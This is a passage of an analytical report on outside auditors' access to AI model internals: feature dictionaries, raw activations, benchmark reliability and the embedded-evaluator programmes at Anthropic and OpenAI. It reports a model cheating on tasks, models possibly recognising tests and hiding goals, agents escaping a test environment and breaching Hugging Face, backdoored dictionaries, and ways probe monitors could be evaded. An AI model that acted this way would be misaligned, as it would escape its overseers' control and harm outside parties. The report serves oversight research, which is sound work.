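| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
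| Little risk from subtly underperforming on safety research | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Little risk from poisoning future models' training data | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Little risk from sabotaging decisions within major governments | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

METR used the information category to judge whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and whether sharing more could easily resolve any ambiguity. A "sufficient" rating in this category does not mean that METR had checked the underlying measurements. The first claim covers only what Anthropic found, so METR could agree with it and still doubt that the assessment would have caught a hidden goal.

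METR's doubts came mainly from the model's behaviour. It thought the model might recognise artificial tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the setups were not identical. METR could discover the cheating because it could run the model itself, but it had no comparable way to test a feature's label.

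METR's questions changed some of its conclusions. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments. A misleading feature label could be such an error, and questions would reveal it only if Anthropic already had reason to doubt the label.

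Anthropic checked METR's review before publication and had the right to veto it, but asked only that one minor point be made less revealing. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the report's 11 February version, because that is the version Anthropic first submitted. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

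## Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope: checking a dictionary someone else trained

METR seems to have had neither the dictionary nor the activations it would have needed to test Anthropic's feature labels. Researchers who study open models, by contrast, can download the weights, compute the raw activations and test a dictionary that someone else trained. Outsiders have done this with several large releases, and their work shows which checks would still be possible if the model were closed.

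### Four releases

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. Google DeepMind both developed these models and trained the dictionaries. The team wanted to help researchers outside industry, for whom training a full set costs too much, and published standard quality scores for each dictionary. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models.

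Researchers outside Meta trained Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B. Its 256 dictionaries cover four positions in each of 32 layers, with two sizes for each position.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Six are base models. The team uses features for development as well as research. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing a feature for Chinese stopped the mixing.

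*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces another set of dictionaries for Qwen3, compares the text used for each release:

| Release | Models | Training text | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Private | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Private | About 16,000 and 65,000 in the tests below |
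| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, a public collection | About 33,000 or 131,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Private | About 33,000 to 131,000 |

Only Llama Scope's users can search the training text to see how often a concept appears, or repeat the training on the same text. Users of the other three have to infer the text's effect from the finished dictionary.

The Qwen team left activations with extreme lengths out of the training data because they made training unstable. The team's description of the training doesn't give the cutoff or any reconstruction scores, so outsiders had to measure these dictionaries themselves.

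### Active features and variance explained

The simplest check is to count how many features are active on an average token (L0). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports this count for 44 public dictionaries on Wikipedia text. A Gemma Scope dictionary with a published L0 of 82 had a measured L0 of 81.5. The largest gap in that collection was between a published 75 and a measured 89. Different text can easily cause a gap of this size, so the published figures seem sound. Researchers can run this check with feature values alone if the developer provides them for every feature.

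Measuring the variance explained requires more access, because the outsider has to subtract the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ from the real activation $\mathbf{x}$. The same study measured it for all the dictionaries and found that the usual score can hide large errors.

In many models, a few tokens have enormous activations that all point in nearly the same direction. Most of the variance then lies along that one direction. Let $w$ be its share of the variance, $U_1$ the unexplained fraction along it, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained fraction of everything else. The total unexplained fraction is:

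$$U = w\,U_1 + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose the dominant direction has 99% of the variance, and the dictionary rebuilds it perfectly but loses half of the remaining variance. Then $U$ is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the developer can truthfully report that the dictionary explains 99.5% of the variance. A dictionary that the researchers trained for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

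These are some of their results for the public dictionaries, with and without the dominant direction:

| Dictionary | L0 | Variance explained | Without the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, 16,384 features | 82 | 79.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B, layer 21, 131,072 features | 110 | 85.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 13, 65,536 features | 60 | 88.7% | 75.2% |
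| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16, 131,072 features | 35 | 68.2% | 67.5% |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 8B, layer 18, 65,536 features (extreme activations removed) | 100 | 72.3% | 71.7% |

The Gemma Scope 2 dictionary has the highest total score in the table, but without the dominant direction it scores lower than the Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The table isn't a ranking of the releases, because the models, layers and numbers of active features all differ. Llama Scope, for example, uses about a third as many active features as the Gemma 2 9B dictionary.

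The Qwen-Scope figures depend on which activations the tester includes. At layer 7, one dictionary did slightly worse on the full sample than always guessing the average activation. Removing the most extreme 0.8% of activations raised its score to 76%. This isn't a flaw in the dictionary if users know to leave out the same activations, but the Qwen team did not publish the cutoff. At layer 30, one dictionary scored about 72% when the researchers removed activations longer than five or ten times the median, and about 93% with a limit of 20 times, which removed nothing. Testers need the raw activations to discover how much the score depends on this choice.

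### Loss recovered

A dictionary can rebuild most of the variance and still lose something the model needs. Loss recovered, which OpenAI also reported for its GPT-4 dictionary, tests for this. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use the measure as one of eight tests. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 10 when zeros replace the layer's activations, 2.0 normally, and 2.4 with rebuilt activations. Then:

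$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{10 - 2.4}{10 - 2.0} = 95\%$$

The remaining 0.4 may still be a large loss of ability. If the losses are in natural-log units, a loss of 2.0 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.4 raises that number to about 11. The percentage also depends on how the tester disables the layer. If replacing each activation with the average gave a loss of 4 instead of 10, the same dictionary would score only 80%.

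To run this test, an outsider has to put rebuilt activations back into the model, which access to raw activations alone does not allow. A developer could run the test for them without revealing any activations. It would help if the developer published all three losses, because readers can calculate the percentage from the losses but can't recover the losses from the percentage.

### SAEBench's other tests

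Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench because small improvements in reconstruction often don't make a dictionary more useful. The other seven tests are:

- **Sparse probing** trains a probe on the one, two or five features that best separate examples of a concept from other text.
- **Feature absorption** looks for features that fail to activate because a narrower one has taken over, as with the initial S of "short".
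- **Automated interpretability** scores labels by how well they predict which passages activate a feature.
- **RAVEL** changes feature values to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checks whether it still expects Parisians to speak French.
- **Unlearning** suppresses features associated with biology, then checks whether the model does worse on questions about hazardous biology but not on other subjects.
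- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a probe that has confused two attributes, such as profession and gender, and tries to correct it by removing a few features.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the features for one profession or other class and checks whether probes for the other classes still work.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran six quality tests five times each on public dictionaries, changing only the random seed. Five of the six come from the list above. The sixth, sae-probes, is a version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. The average scores for two Gemma Scope dictionaries and one Llama Scope dictionary were:

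| Test | Gemma Scope, 16,384 features | Gemma Scope, 65,536 features | Llama Scope, 32,768 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.871 | 0.852 | 0.869 |
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.742 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | Not available |
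| SCR, ten features | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.121 |
| TPP, ten features | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

RAVEL has no Llama score because SAEBench's version of it works only with data for Gemma 2 2B. To check the method, Chanin compared the results for the smaller Gemma Scope dictionary with those that SAEBench's developers had published. All but one score agreed to within 0.012. An outsider could not repeat a developer's evaluation of a closed model in this way without access like Chanin's.

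The repeated runs also show how large a difference between two dictionaries has to be to be meaningful. If each dictionary is tested only once, a gap of 0.004 is enough on sae-probes with one feature. On TPP with 50 features, the gap has to be 0.083, almost as large as the 65,536-feature dictionary's score of 0.094.

Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. Both tests, when set to remove 500 features, gave lower scores the longer a dictionary had trained. On artificial data, where the correct features are known, SCR with ten features ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. A developer that published only these two scores would tell outsiders very little about its dictionary's quality.

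Even the more reliable tests were poor at separating similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four versions of one design, with three seeds each, and calculated 34 scores. Only seven of the scores separated the versions confidently, and four of those measured reconstruction. So SAEBench can identify a poor dictionary, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

### Comparison with random dictionaries

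A score means little unless you know what a bad dictionary would get. Chanin tested two broken versions of the smaller Gemma Scope dictionary. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so each feature kept its values but had another feature's direction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random numbers and kept the same L0. He used less data than in the earlier runs, so the scores for the original dictionary differ from those above.

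| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling made no real difference to the first three tests because they use only feature values. These are the three tests that an outsider with access only to feature values could run. A dictionary could get excellent scores on them even if all its directions were wrong and would steer the model incorrectly.

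The random dictionary's 0.744 is also much better than guessing, which would score about 0.5. With 16,384 random directions, a few will separate the examples of almost any concept fairly well. Someone who sees only the trained dictionary's 0.858 may credit training with far more than the 0.114 it added. Outside researchers need raw activations to make this comparison themselves, unless the developer serves a random dictionary alongside its own as a control, which would take little extra work.

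*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that partly random dictionaries do almost as well as fully trained ones. The researchers trained their own dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, so the paper doesn't directly test Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. They tried three constraints. One fixed the encoder at random values, another fixed the decoder, and the third let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

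The third kind scored lower than a normal dictionary on variance explained (0.79 vs. 0.85), automated interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 vs. 0.72). It scored higher on RAVEL (0.73 vs. 0.72).

However, this dictionary is less random than it sounds. Each direction has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction can satisfy this and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to where it started:

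$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the random starting direction and $\mathbf{t}$ is the concept's direction, both of length 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 0.6 is a high similarity, and the encoder's learning was unrestricted. Good scores for this dictionary therefore don't show that learning was unnecessary.

The two stricter versions are a better test of that, and they did clearly worse on some measures, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variance. With a completely fixed decoder, RAVEL scores were 0.57–0.62, against about 0.72–0.74 for normal dictionaries. But on sparse probing with a single feature, a fixed random decoder could match a trained one at 0.70. This supports the narrower conclusion that good probing scores don't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

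Another control is to randomise the model instead of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites a 2025 report by Heap, Lawson and colleagues that sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features in transformers with random weights. An untrained model has learned nothing about language, so those features must come from the text, the architecture or the dictionary's own training. Anyone can build this control for an open model, but for a closed one the developer would have to run a randomised copy and share its activations.

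### Retraining with different choices

Outsiders who are unhappy with a dictionary can also train their own. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* did this for Qwen3. It covers the chat versions, which are closer to what people use, whereas the Qwen team had covered the base versions. It also replaces the private training text with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection, and adds dictionaries for the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP parts.

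Retraining can also fix a fault that an outsider has found. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removed the dominant direction from Qwen 2.5 7B's activations before training and added it back afterwards. This reduced the error on everything else by 33.9%, with the same number of active features.

Neither project needed the developer's permission, and training a dictionary can take only moderate computing power. Each dictionary in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, using activations for 500 million tokens. If Gemma 2 2B were closed, Google would have to send outside researchers about 4.6 terabytes of activations to cover that many tokens at one layer, at four bytes per number.

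Training one new dictionary would not be enough to show that a feature was missing because of the developer's choice of text, since dictionaries also change with the random seed. An outsider would need to train several dictionaries with different seeds on each set of text.

### Which access each check needs

The table uses the four levels of access introduced at the start: (1) labels and example texts, (2) feature values on the researcher's own prompts, (3) the dictionary's weights, and (4) raw activations.

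| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| L0 and dead features | Level 2, for all features |
| How often a feature misses a known concept | Level 2 |
| Sparse probing and automated interpretability | Level 2 |
| Similarity between feature directions | Level 3 |
| Variance explained | Levels 3 and 4 |
| Feature absorption, SCR and TPP | Levels 3 and 4 |
| Comparison with a random dictionary | Level 4 |
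| Retraining | Level 4, with activations for hundreds of millions of tokens |
| Comparison with an untrained model | Level 4, for a randomised copy of the model |
| Loss recovered, RAVEL and unlearning | Level 2, plus a way to change activations while the model runs |

None of these checks works at level 1. Level 2 allows several, but they all concern what the features do, so an outsider still cannot measure what information the dictionary has lost.

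### What feature values can still show

The most useful check at level 2 is to write prompts with and without a known concept and see which features respond. Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this with GPT-2 small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). Their prompts were sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They knew which two names each sentence contained and in what order, so they could test whether any feature matched one of these facts.

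They scored each feature on precision and recall. Precision is the share of prompts activating the feature that contain the concept, and recall is the share of prompts containing the concept that activate the feature. Suppose an auditor writes 100 requests for help with fraud and 100 harmless requests about money. A feature labelled "fraud" is active on 70 of the first group and 10 of the second:

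$$\text{precision} = \frac{70}{70+10} = 87.5\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{70}{100} = 70\%$$

The feature misses 30% of the fraudulent requests. With only 100 requests, the true miss rate for requests of this kind could plausibly be from about 22% to 40%. The auditor could narrow this range by writing more prompts, and could group them by language or type of fraud to see where the misses occur.

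In this test, the auditor decides what counts as fraud, whereas a sensitivity test measures how a feature responds to passages like its own examples. A "fraud" feature whose examples are all about credit cards could respond to every new passage about credit cards and still miss invoice scams.

The auditor should also test all the other features, since the best one for fraud may have an unrelated label. With 65,000 features, some will fit any set of 200 prompts by luck, so the auditor should choose the feature using half of the prompts and test it on the other half. Testing all the features is possible only if the developer's tool returns every feature value. A tool that shows only the ten strongest features on each token would hide most of the candidates.

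But, as with the harmful requests in French, the auditor can't tell whether the model or the dictionary missed those 30 requests. Makelov and colleagues could investigate such questions because they had the activations. They built a second dictionary from the known facts about each sentence as a benchmark. The sparse autoencoders had interpretable features for the task, but the benchmark dictionary gave better control over the model's answers.

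They also noticed that some of their autoencoders tended to learn only the stronger of two relevant facts, even when the other was almost as strong.

### Whether served features are genuine

These level 2 checks all assume that the feature values come from the stated model and dictionary. Users can confirm this for an open model by running it on the same prompt, applying the published encoder and comparing the results with what a service such as Neuronpedia returns. They can't do this for a closed model, so they might not notice if the developer used an older model or a different version of the dictionary, or set certain features to zero, whether by mistake or on purpose.

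Users also can't assume that a dictionary is harmless because its scores look normal. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a supplier can alter a dictionary so that it changes a model's behaviour while several standard scores barely move.

With access to the encoder and the raw activations, an outsider could recompute every feature value and immediately see any feature that the developer had zeroed. They would still have to trust that the activations came from the right model and prompt. Goyal, Cen and Ho's probes could sometimes detect activations that belonged to a different input, but only in very small classifiers.

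A developer could also let an auditor inspect the code that serves the features. The auditor would record a cryptographic hash of the model and dictionary files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file, and could later use it to check that the files were the same. But they would also need evidence that the program they inspected was the one answering requests. They could get this by repeating a random sample of requests on the developer's own machines, or from hardware that signs a record of the software it is running.

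In principle, cryptography could replace some of this trust. The developer would commit to one set of model weights and one dictionary without revealing them. With each answer, it would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify, without seeing the weights, that they produced the feature values.

Most of the work would go into proving the model's computation, because the dictionary is much smaller. A Qwen-Scope encoder for Qwen3 8B has about 268 million weights (65,536 × 4,096), about 3% as many as the model itself. Producing a proof takes far more computing power than the original calculation, and no developer appears to have published one for features from a frontier model. For now, rerunning a sample of requests under an auditor's supervision looks more practical.

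Any of these methods would show only where the feature values came from, so a dictionary with no feature for fraud would pass as long as the developer reported its values honestly.

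## Embedded evaluators and access proposals in 2026: why raw activations are withheld

Raw activations would let outsiders look for gaps like that one, but they also reveal more about a model than its answers do. Goyal and colleagues note that companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. These concerns don't all apply equally to activations.

### What activations could give away

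The strongest argument for withholding raw activations is that they reveal details of the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds such details even from the evaluators to whom it gives the most access, because they may also work for other companies. Anyone given a raw activation from the residual stream could learn one of these details by counting its entries, which shows how many values the model keeps for each token. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers had to infer such details from the probabilities a model gives to words.

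Activations also record intermediate steps of the model's computation, and a competitor could train its own model to imitate them. The more layers and tokens a developer shares, the more a competitor could learn about what happens between those layers, possibly including some of the parameters. Applying a secret rotation to the activations before sharing them would preserve their usefulness for probes but hardly prevent copying, because a model with rotated axes gives exactly the same answers.

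How serious this is depends on the amount of data shared. For a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, the 8,910 activations in Google DeepMind's probe experiment would take up about 290 megabytes, while those needed to train even a modest dictionary would take up 16 terabytes. A developer might reasonably share enough activations to train probes but not enough to train a dictionary.

Privacy is a weaker reason to prefer a dictionary. Activations from a user's conversation contain much of what the user wrote, but feature values can also reveal that the user asked about an illness or a crime. Auditors can often avoid the problem by writing their own prompts or using public text. Private training data is harder to protect, because outsiders can sometimes extract it through an ordinary API.

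Access could also be misused. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to safety classifiers could learn how to get around them. If a developer monitors its model with linear probes, someone with the activations could train a similar probe and look for harmful prompts that it misses. The same applies to feature values if the monitor uses features.

Finally, someone has to build and supervise the access, and the staff who know how may not have time. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware for working on sensitive data, still require all parties to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks and the workload with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts for visitors and a dedicated liaison. That seems right for documents and interviews but less certain for activations in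 bulk, because leaked activations could help a competitor imitate the model, a risk that an accountant's access to a client's books doesn't pose.

### Whether a dictionary is safer

Whether a dictionary avoids these risks depends on what the developer shares. Outsiders who have the feature values and the decoder can compute the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so only the reconstruction error stays hidden. In the three-number example, the error was only the third entry, and a better dictionary with a feature along the third axis would reveal the whole activation.

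Withholding raw activations hides at most the fraction of their variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained, $U$. $U$ was up to 35% for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and about 21% for one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries. As developers improve their dictionaries, $U$ shrinks and withholding the activations protects less. The decoder also reveals the length of the activations, because its columns all have the same length.

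The information that protects the developer may also be what an auditor needs, as with the unfamiliar jailbreaks in Google DeepMind's experiment.

Withholding the decoder offers more protection, since outsiders then have the feature values but not the directions. The values also take up much less space than raw activations. In Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, an average of 121 features are active on each token, and storing their positions and values takes about 730 bytes, compared with about 33,000 for the raw activation. A competitor could still train a model to predict the features, but it would have less information to train on.

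Labels are an exception to this trade-off, because they make features easier to understand without revealing any more of the activation. There is therefore a good case for sharing a dictionary to explain the model to the public, but its security benefit comes mainly from the information it omits.

### Where a dictionary fits in proposals for deeper access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked researchers what access they needed and reviewed what published studies had used. They found that researchers had dropped some projects for lack of access. Most evaluations only required prompting a model and reading its answers, preferably with the option to fine-tune it first, but interpretability research often required both reading and changing the model's internals.

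They recommended that developers build a research API with stable model versions, output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models and more information about each model. They left activations out of this core list, but wrote that access to internals might become more important if interpretability produced reliable, standardised methods. The success of linear probes at detecting harmful intent suggests that such methods have begun to appear, although the lie-detection results show that these probes can fail on new kinds of deception.

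Their taxonomy lists activations and attention separately from the residual stream, so a developer could promise "activations" in this sense and still withhold the residual stream values on which Anthropic and OpenAI trained their largest published dictionaries. It also has an entry for outside researchers running their own calculations on a model's internals, but none for receiving the results of a calculation the developer chose, which is what a feature dictionary provides.

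In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In a January 2026 proposal, Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability and, by giving them more time and context, less likely to overstate one. Outsiders can also have more confidence in a company's claims if someone else has checked them.

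Charnock and colleagues define three access levels:

| Level | Access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with minimal information about the model | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with substantial information | Significant increases in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, with comprehensive information | Step-changes in capability, or when a release depends on the result |

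Grey-box access (AL2) covers any limited view of a model's internals, so a developer could plausibly claim to offer it by providing either labelled features alone or raw activations from several layers. An auditor would need to know which the developer meant before relying on the AL2 label.

*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. At the highest level, which the paper considers not yet feasible, they can rule out significant deception by the company. A feature dictionary that auditors can't check against raw activations would fit only the lower levels, because the auditors have to trust the company that trained it.

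The paper also suggests using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. A feature dictionary does something similar for activations, though the paper's summary does not mention dictionaries. In both cases, auditors would need a way to find out what had been left out.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

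On September 18, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its partner for embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can follow a model through training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic adds that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators should see.

AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 researchers signed a letter on the day of the announcement asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they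 assess. By that standard, Accenture's independence is doubtful. METR uses its own funding and says it accepts none from AI companies or their executives, but critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it aims to narrow the gap between the company's and evaluators' understanding of its systems. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

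Activations are not on this list of exclusions. If Anthropic's risk teams use them, METR's staff may be able to as well. But activations reveal part of the architecture, so Anthropic could withhold them. According to Clubic, the company generally tries to share architectural information after an internal review when the stakes justify it, so METR could at least ask for them.

METR is the only organisation with employee-level access at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report.

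### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, but does not mention activations.

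An assessor can compute activations from a checkpoint, but only by running it with the right tools. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo, which is studying whether models secretly work against their developers, will be able to send queries to checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, feasibility or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. METR will sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and examine its monitoring records. These terms give Apollo and METR a lot of information about training, but do not guarantee access to the model's activations.

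Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI does cover model internals. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

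Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could still improve OpenAI's models, and an outside company may notice things that OpenAI's staff missed. But other researchers would again depend on an intermediary to choose what they see, as they did with Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama. The quoted terms do not offer them the activations or any dictionary that Goodfire might train.

Critics argue that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Talking to employees matters for interpretability too,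 because they could tell assessors that a dictionary had failed an internal test or that a better one existed.

### Who controls publication

Even evaluators who see raw activations may not be free to publish what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work an assessor created using those models, which would presumably include a probe or a dictionary.

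Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI also endorsed editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control on October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One of the people said the proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

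Anthropic said that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

The final terms for METR at Anthropic go further than the 2025 contracts. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can publicly dispute a redaction if it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Apollo's terms at OpenAI similarly let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but OpenAI can remove the evidence behind those conclusions. Apollo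 also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

In November, METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project separate from the embedded programme. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The redactions included some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

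A redacted report on a model's internals could state that a probe detected deception but omit the layer, the training examples and the score. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, much as readers of a system card have to trust the developer's feature labels. The report would still be an improvement on the system card if the evaluator is independent and saw the activations.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

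The main outside investigation of a serious AI incident so far had much narrower access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident.

According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved. So they could not have tested it on new prompts with a dictionary or a probe, whichever form of access OpenAI preferred. OpenAI might have saved activations from the original runs, but the public accounts describe transcripts.

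Even the transcripts were incomplete at first. The researchers had planned one two-day visit but made three visits, and they received a fuller set only on the last, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reports that they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

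### What the law requires

Legal duties do little to settle what evaluators should see. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On their reading, black-box access can sometimes be enough. Even the Code's middle standard does not specify whether a company should provide features or raw activations.

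California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach did not qualify, according to Goyal and colleagues. Even when an incident does qualify, a duty to report it does not oblige the developer to let outsiders examine the model. California sued OpenAI in November over the breach and other incidents, and the case may bring more evidence to light, but a lawsuit does not give researchers regular access.

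The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. The embedded programmes therefore depend mainly on voluntary promises and private contracts.

### Designs between features and activations

A developer that won't release raw activations can still let outsiders use them indirectly or under supervision. Four designs would each address a different limitation of a developer-trained dictionary:

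| Design | What it restores | What it still hides |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders choose the dictionary's training text | Some control over which concepts get features | The reconstruction error, and concepts nobody thought to include |
| Outsiders submit jobs that run on the developer's machines | Probes on raw activations, and dictionaries with other seeds, sizes and sparsity settings | Individual activations, and any results the developer blocks |
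| The developer reports the error with every feature reading | A warning when the dictionary misses a lot | What it missed |
| Outsiders work on site with raw activations | Nearly all the checks that reading activations allows | The data from everybody else, and possibly part of the findings |

An auditor who could choose some of a dictionary's training text might need to add very little to get a feature for a particular concept. The Claude 3 Sonnet results suggest that a dictionary with 100,000 live features has about an even chance of including a concept mentioned once per 100,000 tokens, or about 5,000 times in 500 million training tokens. If each mention were in a separate 100-token passage, the added text would make up only 0.1% of the total. The auditor could supply ten times as much to make a feature more likely.

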